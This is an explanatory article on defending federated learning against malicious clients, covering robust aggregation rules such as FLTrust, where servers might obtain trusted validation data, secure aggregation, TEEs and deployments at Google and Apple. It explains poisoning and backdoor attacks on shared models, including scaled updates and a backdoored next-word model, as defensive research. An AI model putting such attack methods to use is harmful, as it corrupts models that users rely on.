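# Where a federated learning server can get clean validation data

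## Why a federated server needs data of its own

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that produced it. A central server holds the model, and the clients (phones, hospitals, banks) hold the data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the server only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. People type passwords and private messages on their phones, and a company has good reason not to keep copies of these in a data centre.

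The same arrangement prevents the server's operator from checking what the clients did. A malicious client can send an update that no honest training would produce, and the server has no examples to test it on. Some defences therefore give the server a trusted set, a small collection of examples that it treats as clean and uses to judge updates. Papers also call this a root, validation or auxiliary dataset. Getting one is awkward because federated learning is meant to keep client data off the server.

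### One training round

McMahan and colleagues were writing about what the field now calls cross-device federated learning, in which very many phones or similar devices each take part rarely and the server knows almost nothing about any of them. They expected a phone to join only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and only for a few rounds a day. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, with parameters w.
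2. Each chosen client i starts from w and runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data, which nudges the parameters towards fewer errors. It ends with a local model wᵢ and returns the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
3. The server combines the updates into a single vector g and sets w ← w + αg, where α is a step size.

The combining rule in step 3 is where everything below happens. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, Federated Averaging or FedAvg:

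g = Σ (nᵢ / N) gᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples on client i and N is the total across the clients in the round. FedAvg is still the most common rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

Client data is usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Its distribution differs from one client to the next, because one person texts in Spanish about football and another photographs only dogs. McMahan and colleagues showed that FedAvg handles these differences reasonably well, but it does not handle clients that deliberately send false updates.

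Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter, and nine honest clients send +1. If the tenth sends −1, the average is 0.8, which does little harm. If it sends −19, the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the model moves as far backwards as it should have moved forwards. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one client that knows what the others sent can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any target vector by choosing its own update. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for a participant that may do anything at all.)

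Attacks of this sort are a form of poisoning, which corrupts data or updates so that the trained model fails, either generally or on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's answer when an input contains a chosen trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird and otherwise works normally. In the paper's experiments, one attacker selected in a single round brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who could tamper only with training data needed 400 clients.

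They also point out that secure aggregation, a privacy measure, makes this easier. This cryptographic protocol lets the server learn the sum of many updates but no single one, so the server cannot pick out a wildly scaled update or use any defence that inspects updates one at a time.

### Why comparing updates with each other is not enough

If the server does see individual updates, the obvious repair is to guard against outliers. In the ten-client example, the median of the updates is +1, whatever the tenth client sends. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, the rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. These methods have the advantage of needing no data on the server, but they all depend on the honest updates being a majority and looking roughly alike.

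Trusting the majority can fail because most of the clients may be malicious. If six of the ten clients send −1, the median is −1, and the server cannot tell from the updates which group is honest. In a cross-device system, an attacker can create fake clients instead of breaking into phones.

Differences between honest clients make the limit tighter. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure these differences with two numbers, G and B. At every setting of the model, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean gradient must be at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that mean. They prove that no algorithm working from the clients' messages can give a useful guarantee once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). With B = 0 that is the familiar half; with B² = 1 it is a third, and with B² = 2 a quarter.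 Below the threshold an error remains that no algorithm can remove. For n clients of which f are malicious, it is at least

(1/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ is a constant describing how sharply the loss curves. With 100 clients and B² = 1, going from 20 attackers to 30 raises the middle fraction from 0.5 to 3, a sixfold increase.

The proof shows that the server can't determine from client messages alone which clients are honest. Suppose a small group of clients pulls the model towards some point z, and everyone else pulls it towards the origin. The small group may be honest and have unusual data, while an equal number of the others are malicious, or the small group may itself be malicious. The server receives identical messages in both cases, and any model it chooses is bad in at least one of them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with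 Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives its own lower bound from a similar construction, in which two problems with different solutions lead a robust combining rule to the same output.

This also happens in experiments. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attackers. The data was non-IID and had fewer examples of some digits. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%, because Krum and the median had discarded the clients with the rarer digits. In a second experiment, 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's update. Accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, against 92.73% for plain averaging. No filter can catch the copies, because each one is a valid update.

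Better rules recover much of this loss. Karimireddy and colleagues average updates in small random groups before applying a rule, which brought the median back to 95.59% in the first experiment but only to 78.60% in the second. Another rule, which shrinks updates that lie too far from a running estimate of the mean, lost almost nothing in either experiment. The same paper shows that the error floor can vanish when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. A server without data therefore has some defence, but it remains exposed to a malicious majority and in general cannot tell a client with rare data from one with invented data.

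### Scoring updates against a trusted set

A trusted set gives the server evidence that did not come from the clients. In the two-case puzzle above, a few examples from the honest population would help the server tell whether anything real lies near z.

The simplest way to use the set is to test each update on it. The server adds client i's update to the current model and measures the resulting model's accuracy or loss (a number that grows as predictions get worse) on the trusted examples. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) defines two filters based on this idea. Error Rate based Rejection discards the client models that most worsen the global model's error rate on the set, and Loss Function based Rejection does the same with the loss. A rule such as the median then combines the remaining models.

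Checking a model's accuracy on a clean trusted set can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model is accurate on ordinary inputs and the set contains nothing else. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a version of their attack to pass detectors that check accuracy on the main task.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, who also judge loss-based rejection ineffective in many cases, use the set to obtain a direction. In every round the server trains on its trusted examples, starting from the same global model as the clients, and gets an update of its own, g₀. It then gives client i the score

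sᵢ = ReLU(cos(gᵢ, g₀))

where the cosine is 1 for two updates pointing the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Next it stretches or shrinks each update to the length of g₀, so that ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ. The global update is the weighted average g = Σ sᵢḡᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

Let g₀ = (2, 0), which has length 2, and suppose three clients send updates. Clients 1 and 2 are honest but have different data. Client 3 is malicious and has scaled up its update.

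| Client | Update gᵢ | Length | Cosine with g₀ | Score sᵢ | Rescaled update ḡᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| 3 | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

An equal-weight average of the raw updates would be about (−8.7, 14.5), almost entirely because of the attacker. FLTrust gives [0.6 × (1.2, 1.6) + 0.8 × (1.6, −1.2)] / 1.4, or about (1.43, 0), and client 3 has no effect on the result.

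A cleverer attacker would keep its cosine positive. If client 3 sends (30, 40), its score is 0.6 and the result becomes (1.36, 0.48), which is about 19 degrees off course. The attacker still has some influence, but it can no longer increase that influence by scaling up its update.

Cao and colleagues removed parts of the rule one at a time and tested it on unevenly distributed MNIST data, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 trusted examples. The full rule kept the error rate at 0.05 or 0.06 under every attack they tried. Without the ReLU step, the error rate was 0.28 with no attack and at least 0.90 under attack. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies its update raised the error rate to 0.94. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 0.21, so a set far too small to train a good model can still be good enough to judge clients' updates.

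The rule also works against malicious majorities that defeat the median. On the same data, it withstood existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious, and attacks tailored to it with between 40% and 60% malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues also prove an error bound for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true of neural networks, and that the trusted set and every client's data come from the same distribution.

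That last assumption is hard to meet in practice. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the trusted set at random from the clients' pooled, clean training data. A real operator can't do that without collecting clients' data, which federated learning promises not to do. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label a hundred examples, which is easy enough for handwritten digits but much harder for private messages. According to McMahan and colleagues, a task suits federated learning when, among other things, training on real device data has a clear advantage over training on proxy data, their term for stand-ins already available in the data centre. People's text messages don't read like Wikipedia, and their phone photos don't look much like the ones on Flickr. The stronger the case for federating a task, the worse the available stand-ins are likely to be, and FLTrust stops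 working when its trusted set differs too much from the clients' data.

### Four sources and three tests

An operator can ask employees or consenting users for examples. It can use public data or data it already holds. It can generate examples with a pretrained model, such as a language model or an image generator. Or it can try to reconstruct plausible examples from the global model, its training history or generators that the clients train.

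Privacy cost is the first thing to ask about each of these: how much does the server learn about people whose data was meant to stay put? A volunteer's typed sentences expose the volunteer. An image reconstructed from the global model may expose someone who never agreed to anything. Two technical protections can lower this cost. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is isolated hardware that runs attested code, meaning code whose identity outsiders can verify, on data that the machine's operator cannot read. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies it with strength ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

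Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, but about 22,000 at ε = 10, which on its own is a very weak privacy guarantee.

Realism means that the examples resemble what the clients hold, and that the operator can obtain them in a deployment of millions of phones, not only in a simulation with a hundred clients. With an unrealistic set, the server gives low scores to honest clients whose data the set happens to leave out.

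The remaining test is how easily the data could be poisoned. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the trusted set is corrupt, which they say could happen through data taken from the internet or through a malicious insider. Examples reconstructed from the global model carry a similar risk, because malicious clients may already have helped train that model. An attacker who can influence the trusted set can steer g₀ in a chosen direction, and the server will then give its highest scores to updates that point the same way.

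## What production servers can see and what data they hold

A trusted set helps only if the server can check each client's update against it separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates, so an operator needs to know whether its deployment uses secure aggregation before spending money on collecting examples.

### Scoring a sum instead of an update

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe Google's system for Android phones, which they believed was the first federated learning system in production. A round typically involves a few hundred phones. If engineers have turned on secure aggregation, the phones and the server exchange messages four times. The first two exchanges set up shared secrets among the phones. In the third, each phone adds a mask of random-looking numbers to its update and uploads it,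 and the server sums the masked updates. In the fourth, the phones reveal just enough secrets for the server to remove the masks from the total.

In a simplified version with three phones and one parameter, suppose the true updates are 1, 1 and −19, and the phones have agreed on masks of 5, −8 and 3, which add up to zero. The server receives 6, −7 and −16, which add up to −17, the same total as the true updates. Real masks come from a very large range of numbers, so the server can't learn anything about a phone's true update from the masked update alone.

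Suppose a cohort has 1,000 clients and the server has computed its own update, g₀ = (1, 0), from a trusted set. The 999 honest clients also send (1, 0), and one attacker sends (−1, 0). Scored alone, the attacker's update has a cosine of −1 with g₀, so FLTrust, the scoring rule of Cao and colleagues, gives it zero weight. But the average of all 1,000 updates is (0.998, 0), and its cosine with g₀ is exactly 1.

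If the attacker sends (0, 1000) instead, the average becomes (0.999, 1) and the cosine falls to about 0.71. The server can tell that something is wrong with the round, but not which client is responsible. It can only discard the whole round, including 999 honest updates, and the attacker can repeat the attack in the next one.

Scoring smaller sums helps a little. The server's workload grows with the square of the number of users, so Google's 2019 system ran the protocol separately in groups of some minimum size and then added the group totals without hiding them, which means a server could score each total. With ten groups of 100, an oversized update would make the operator lose 100 updates instead of 1,000, but an attacker's update of ordinary length would still be only one of the 100 in its group's total. Later protocols use larger sums, whose scores reveal less about any one client. *Federated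 Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's newer version handles thousands of clients per round.

### Where the server does handle single updates

Google has not used secure aggregation for everything. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on Google's phone keyboard, describes it as an extra layer that applies "when so configured". By June 2023 Gboard had launched a small typing-correction model trained with secure aggregation, and that month it launched its first language model to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. Other models relied on access controls and code review for protection. The service averaged updates immediately, did not log them, and gave no one access to them.

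In that arrangement the server's software handles each update in memory, so it could score each one. FLTrust would be easier to add than most defences. Its score for a client depends only on that client's update and g₀, so the software could rescale the update, weight it, add it to a running total and delete it. Krum and the median need all the updates together, so the software would have to keep them until the round ends. Scoring would add little privacy risk as long as the software never recorded individual scores. A log showing that one phone's update differed from g₀ would reveal something about what the phone's owner types.

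Turning secure aggregation off to score updates is a more serious step, because all the honest users must then trust the operator not to read their messages, just so that it can catch a few poisoners. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the next-word model used in Gboard. They recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, and could also recover their order, and so the sentences. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone didn't prevent the attack.

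Cryptographers have tried to provide both kinds of protection. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several protocols that apply robust rules to hidden updates. One of them, PRFL, combines FLTrust with multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The obstacle is that comparing two hidden numbers takes a lot of computation, and robust rules need many comparisons. The paper's own protocol does not address this problem. Its server receives plain updates, filters them by cosine similarity and proves to outsiders that it followed the rule. The protocol also assumes a cross-silo setting, where the clients are organisations such as hospitals rather than phones.

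### Scoring inside a trusted execution environment

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer another way, because software inside one can examine individual contributions while the operator sees only the result. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed moving Google's server-side processing into TEEs and publishing the code. They objected to cryptographic aggregation partly because it is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. A dishonest server could fill a cohort of 1,000 with 999 of its own clients, subtract their updates from the total and read the remaining client's update.

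Google has since put the design into production for Gboard, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, reported in September 2026. Phones in the new system upload encrypted training examples instead of updates:

1. The phone checks a public log for the software that manages the encryption keys and for an access policy, which names the programs that may process the data.
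2. It encrypts its examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them.
3. The key-management software, which itself runs in TEEs, gives the decryption keys only to TEEs running the named programs.
4. One of those programs trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the results.

Daly and colleagues list the design's aims as verifiable privacy, larger models and less coordination between phones, but the design also restricts poisoning. Code in the TEE computes the gradients, so a malicious client can't scale up an update or craft it parameter by parameter. The client can still upload false examples, but in the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor planted that way needed 50 times as many clients as one planted through crafted updates.

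An operator could add update scoring to such a system. Programs can load extra data at run time, and that data could include a trusted set. The program's code is public because the access policy contains it, but the extra data is not. An attacker could read the scoring rule without seeing the examples. Outside auditors couldn't see the examples either, so they would have to trust the operator's claim that the set was clean and fair to unusual users.

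Differential privacy would also require a change to FLTrust. Private training shortens, or clips, each user's contribution to a maximum length and adds enough noise to hide any contribution of that length. Multiplying a clipped contribution by a score between 0 and 1 never makes it longer, so the same noise still covers it. But FLTrust also divides by the sum of the scores, which depends on every user's data, so the program would have to add noise to the sum as well or divide by a fixed number.

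The TEE now has access to real typing data from many users, so a program could draw validation examples from it. Those examples would be realistic, but they would come from the same clients the server is trying to check. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations that affect their security.

Meta's Papaya system, according to the same paper, computes gradients on the phone and uses Intel's TEEs on the server to aggregate updates. The server could score updates inside those TEEs too, but Papaya is asynchronous. Phones send updates whenever they finish, so some will have started from an older global model. FLTrust compares updates that start from the same model, so the server would need a g₀ for each version still in use. Intel's OpenFL puts TEEs on clients as well, so the server can confirm what code produced an update before accepting it. This blocks crafted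 updates without a trusted set, but it requires suitable hardware on every client and doesn't prevent clients from training on false data.

### The data these companies keep on their servers

Google has held examples of what people type. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) compares a next-word model trained on phones with the same kind of model trained on a server. Google trained the server model on text from Gboard users in the United States who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's own apps. It cut the snippets to a few words and removed personally identifiable information. The training data contained about 7.5 billion sentences, averaging 4.1 words. Google set aside another 25,000 sentences each for testing and evaluation.

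Either of these smaller sets is 250 times the size of the 100-example set that Cao and colleagues found sufficient for handwritten digits. But Google used them to evaluate finished models, and the results show how a server-held set can mislead. The researchers measured recall, the share of words for which the model's top prediction was correct, on the logged snippets and on text stored on phones:

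| Model | Recall on logged snippets | Recall on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the server | 16.5% | 15.0% ± 0.5 |
| Trained on phones | 16.4% | 15.8% ± 0.3 |

The two models do equally well on the logs. The federated model does better on the phones, though the error ranges just touch, and it did slightly better in a live test. The likely reason is that the logs are incomplete. They covered only Google's apps, cut long sentences short, and have no category for social media apps, which supplied 16% of the text on phones. If a trusted set had the same gaps, the server would evaluate clients' social media posts against text typed into other apps.

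Google also trained an emoji prediction model on similar data. *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019) describes training it on a server with about 370 million anonymised snippets from users who had opted in, of which about 11 million contained an emoji.

For testing and tuning, engineers have also used text that doesn't come from their users. Bonawitz and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example of proxy data for keyboard text. They used such data to test code and choose settings in simulation, and sometimes to pretrain a model before refining it on phones. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) also recommends proxy data for trying out algorithms, but warns that how a simulation divides examples among its simulated clients matters most for realism. By 2023 Zhang and colleagues were pretraining Gboard's language models on C4, a public collection of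 web text, which let them add differential privacy with almost no loss in quality.

More recently, Google has used text written by language models. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe prompting a large model to turn web articles into chats, or to invent messages that someone might send to family. Pretraining on this text improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% relative to pretraining on ordinary web text. Training on real users' data afterwards still improved the models significantly, and Xu and Zhang call that step critical. Google also used synthetic text to fine-tune its proofreading model, giving more weight to examples that resembled real typing. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes generating pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, both to test models and to improve them. Such a dataset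 would be a good candidate for a trusted set because people can inspect it before use, but neither source describes using it to score clients.

Apple does more of the evaluation on the device. The system that Paulik and colleagues described in 2021 sends candidate models or settings to phones, which test them on local data and return the results. According to Daly and colleagues, it led to models for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard. In 2025 Apple described a way to improve synthetic emails. Phones whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics compare a sample of recent emails with synthetic ones and report, with differential privacy, which synthetic ones are closest. This gives the server realistic synthetic emails, which Apple uses to test and improve features such as email summaries. Apple presents them as material for developing models, not for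 judging updates.

Google also evaluates models on examples that stay on phones. In the 2019 system, phones could test the current model on local examples kept out of training, and Google then compared finished models in live experiments. These checks can show that a model has become worse, and they don't need any examples on the server. But they test the combined model, so they can't identify the client that damaged it. Malicious phones can also report false results.

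No public source appears to show a cross-device deployment scoring individual updates against a trusted set. The documented uses of server-held data at Google and Apple are training, pretraining, tuning, simulation and evaluation. The description of Meta's Papaya covers how updates arrive and how the server combines them, but doesn't mention validation examples. A company might keep such a defence secret, so the lack of public sources doesn't prove that nobody uses one. But the evidence that update scoring works comes from simulations because, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), most researchers in the field have no access to millions of real devices.

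### The claim about Gboard employees

In a well-known paper, Cao and colleagues write that Google builds a trusted root dataset for its next-word prediction model by having its own staff type on Gboard. This is their only example from a real deployment, and if correct, it would largely explain where such data can come from. They cite a Google blog post from April 2017.

McMahan and Ramage's 2017 post, *Federated Learning*, doesn't support the claim. They don't mention employees typing, a root dataset or any other set of examples for checking updates. They say that Google was testing federated learning on Gboard's query suggestions, which are searches the keyboard offers while someone types. They mention predicting text from what people type only as a hope for the future. They also describe developing, training and evaluating models without direct access to raw data, and say that the server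 averages updates immediately and stores none of them individually.

The documented source of typed text is users who agreed to share snippets. Google may also have asked employees to type for it, since companies often try out products on their own staff, but the cited post is not evidence that it did. Even if Google collected text from employees, that would not show that it used the text to score updates.

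### How many clients an attacker controls

Whether the missing defence matters depends on the size of the attack. Cao and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious in their main experiments. Bonawitz and colleagues reported about 10 million daily active devices in 2019, a fifth of which would be about 2 million phones. Gboard had more than a billion installs by then, and a fifth of those would be more than 200 million.

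Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that attackers of a production system can't operate on that scale. They put the realistic share of compromised clients at 0.1% or less, and lower still for attackers who craft updates directly. They studied attacks meant to damage the model generally, and found that defences that take little computation, such as a limit on the length of each update, kept these attacks from doing much harm.

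An attacker share of 0.1% means an average of one attacker in a cohort of 1,000. In the earlier example with updates of length 1, one attacker moved the average from 1 to 0.998. Averaging over so many updates makes an attacker hard to detect, but it also makes the attacker weak, provided that something limits the length of its update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so it can't measure their length. It must either rely on each phone to clip its own update honestly or require a cryptographic proof of the length. One of the protocols that Lesaignoux and colleagues list supports such proofs.

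When malicious clients are rare, a filter can also discard more honest updates than malicious ones. Suppose 0.1% of clients are malicious, and a filter catches all of them but wrongly rejects 1% of honest updates. In a cohort of 1,000, it discards about ten honest updates for each malicious one, and the clients it wrongly rejects are likely to be those whose data the trusted set represents badly. Discarding every round that includes a malicious client would lose even more honest updates, because the chance that a random cohort of 1,000 contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

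The case against scoring is weaker for backdoors, because an attacker who wants to change the model's answer to only one kind of input may need very few clients. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers planted a working backdoor with only 0.01% of the clients. However, the attack relied on scaling up their updates, so a limit on update length would have weakened it, and a trusted set of ordinary examples might not have exposed the backdoor.

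A small share of all installs can also be a large share of the phones available for training. Google requires attestation, a check that a genuine device and app are taking part, which makes it harder to fake thousands of clients. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't stop a content farm that uses real phones. Because phones take part only while charging, an attacker who keeps its phones permanently plugged in will be over-represented among those available. In 2019, at most about 10,000 devices participated at once, so 1,000 phones would be a tenth of that number if the server accepted them all. However, Google limits how often a phone may contribute.

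Population size also matters. A model for a language with 100,000 active users is far easier to attack than one for English, because 1,000 phones are 1% of its clients. In a cross-silo system of twenty hospitals, one compromised hospital is 5% of the clients, and Lesaignoux and colleagues design for cases in which up to half are malicious. Servers in such systems may also receive plain updates, as theirs does, which lets them score each one.

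## How large and how representative the set must be

The figure of 100 examples comes from experiments by Cao and colleagues and applies only to their way of using the validation set. A server that uses the set to measure accuracy needs many more examples than one that uses it only to find an update direction. Either can fail even with thousands of examples if the set leaves out a whole kind of client data.

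### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model is right on 90% of client data. Its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its accuracy measured on 100 examples is 3 percentage points, so about a third of the time the measured figure will fall below 87% or above 93%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 examples, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

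The server can estimate the effect of a client's update more precisely by testing the model with and without the update on the same examples. If the sample happens to contain many hard examples, both versions score lower, and the difference between their scores changes little. Only the examples that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

Suppose the current model scores 90% and a client's update lowers this to 88%. When both models are tested on the same n examples, the current model alone is right on 3% of them and the updated model alone is right on 1%. The standard error of the difference is √((0.04 − 0.02²) / n), which is 2.0 points for 100 examples. It would be 4.4 points if each model were tested on its own random sample of 100. Even at 2.0 points, the error is as large as the drop, so a filter strict enough to catch the drop would also discard many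 harmless updates. With 900 shared examples, the error falls to 0.66 points, a third of the drop.

### Finding a direction

An accuracy test records only whether the model got each example right, while training on an example yields a value for every parameter. FLTrust also needs less precision, because it checks only whether a client's update points in roughly the same direction as the server's update, g₀.

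A simplified calculation shows how much error the method can tolerate. Let v be the update that all the honest clients' data together would produce, and suppose that the random noise from a single example has 100 times the squared length of v. If the server computes its own update, g₀, by averaging over n examples, the squared length of the noise is divided by n, so the cosine between g₀ and v is about 1/√(1 + 100/n). With 100 examples the cosine is 0.71, so the angle between g₀ and v is about 45 degrees.

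In a model with many thousands of parameters, random noise in the server's update g₀ is almost at right angles to any client's update. It makes g₀ longer without tilting it towards any client, so every client's cosine similarity with g₀ shrinks by about the same factor. If the noise is as large as the noise-free update, a client that would have scored 0.8 scores 0.57, and one that would have scored 0.6 scores 0.42. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so the common factor cancels. The noise also lengthens every rescaled update by about 40%, which a smaller step size can offset.

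Real gradient noise is less regular than this, but Cao and colleagues' method worked with even fewer than 100 examples per round. Their server computed g₀ from one random batch in each round, using 32 of the 100 examples on most datasets and 64 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. But only random errors cancel, and a set that lacks a class makes g₀ wrong in the same way in every round.

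### What the FLTrust experiments tested

Cao and colleagues used six datasets: two versions of MNIST, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, images of colorectal cancer tissue, and sensor readings from the phones of 30 people walking, sitting or climbing stairs. As in the MNIST tests described earlier, they usually had 100 clients, 20 attackers and 100 trusted examples. Every client took part in every round.

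"FLTrust: Byzantine-robust Federated Learning via Trust Bootstrapping" tests clean sets of 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5, a non-IID version of MNIST in which half the images of each digit go to one group of clients. With 100 examples, the error rate under attack was close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger sets lowered it only slightly. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so this is weak evidence about how many examples photographs or text would require.

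The larger problem is that Cao and colleagues sampled the trusted examples from the clients' own clean data, then removed them from the clients. In the phone-sensor experiment, the server held readings from the same 30 people whose phones were the clients. The experiments therefore assume that the operator has already found a source of clean data, and show what happens after that.

Cao and colleagues also tested less representative sets by taking a growing share of the examples from one class and spreading the rest over the other classes. The table gives error rates without an attack and under the adaptive attack, which they optimised against FLTrust with full knowledge of the system. With ten classes, an error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing.

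| Share of the set from one class | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
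| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates a good deal of imbalance. When one class makes up a 0.4 share of the set, with 40 examples against six or seven of each other class, the error rate rises by at most 0.07. At a share of 0.6, with four or five examples of each other class, the results on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 collapse under attack. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.8 ruins the model even when every client is honest.

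In the Fashion-MNIST rows, the error rate without an attack is 0.16 at a share of 0.8, only 5 points worse than with a balanced set. An operator who tested the unbalanced set only on honest clients would probably accept it, but an adaptive attacker would then reduce the model to guessing.

Even the most skewed of these sets consists of real client data in the wrong proportions. Data from another source can also differ in style, camera, vocabulary or date, and *FL-OA* (2026) describes a mismatch between the server's set and the devices' data as normal in practice. Other groups' experiments also show that FLTrust is sensitive to this mismatch. *martFL* (2023), which compares methods for a data marketplace, found that FLTrust depends heavily on its trusted set and matches an older rival only when the set is unbiased. *FedIDM* (2026) reports that FLTrust's performance can degrade when the set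 differs from the overall client distribution.

Very small sets fail because they leave out some classes. *FedGuard* (2025) gave FLTrust a trusted set of 0.01% of the data, which is six of MNIST's 60,000 training images, too few to cover the ten digits. FLTrust's accuracy in one of the tests was 26%.

### Why more examples don't cure a mismatch

Cao and colleagues' convergence theorem says how the size of the set, |D₀|, should matter. It bounds the distance between the model after t rounds, wᵗ, and the best possible model, w*:

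‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

The first term is meant to shrink toward zero as training continues, leaving only the second. Δ₁ is roughly proportional to √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the size of the set, so quadrupling the set roughly halves Δ₁.

The theorem does not guarantee that training makes progress. Its first term shrinks to zero only if 1 − ρ is below 1, which never happens with the step size used in the proof. If x is the ratio of the loss's smallest curvature to its largest, 1 − ρ is at least √(1 − x²/4) + x, which exceeds 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The proof allows the global update to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, which is enough to move the model in the wrong direction.

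One step of the proof is still useful because it shows that, close to the best model, the server's own update g₀ differs from the true gradient by at most about 4Δ₁. The square-root rule therefore applies to the quality of g₀. But an operator can't use it to decide how many examples to collect, because the digit model in these experiments has more than 100,000 parameters, and the bound is far too loose to explain why 100 examples were enough.

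The theorem's assumption that trusted and client data share one distribution matters even more. Without it, a larger trusted set only makes g₀ a more precise estimate of the wrong update. Suppose the model is a single number w that estimates an average. Each client's data average 10, and the trusted examples average 12. While w is below 10, the honest updates and g₀ are all positive. Between 10 and 12, the honest updates are negative and g₀ is positive, so FLTrust gives every honest client a score of zero. If all the clients are honest, the model stops near 10 and no one notices a problem. But a single attacker who sends a positive update gets all the weight and can move the model to 12. The results on Fashion-MNIST follow a similar pattern, with a small loss when all clients are honest and a very large one under attack.

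A newer theorem includes the mismatch explicitly. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, study a related rule that weights updates by their agreement with a trusted gradient. They let f be the average loss of the honest clients and f₀ the loss on the server's data, and assume that at every setting of the model

‖∇f₀ − ∇f‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁‖∇f‖², with η₁ < 1

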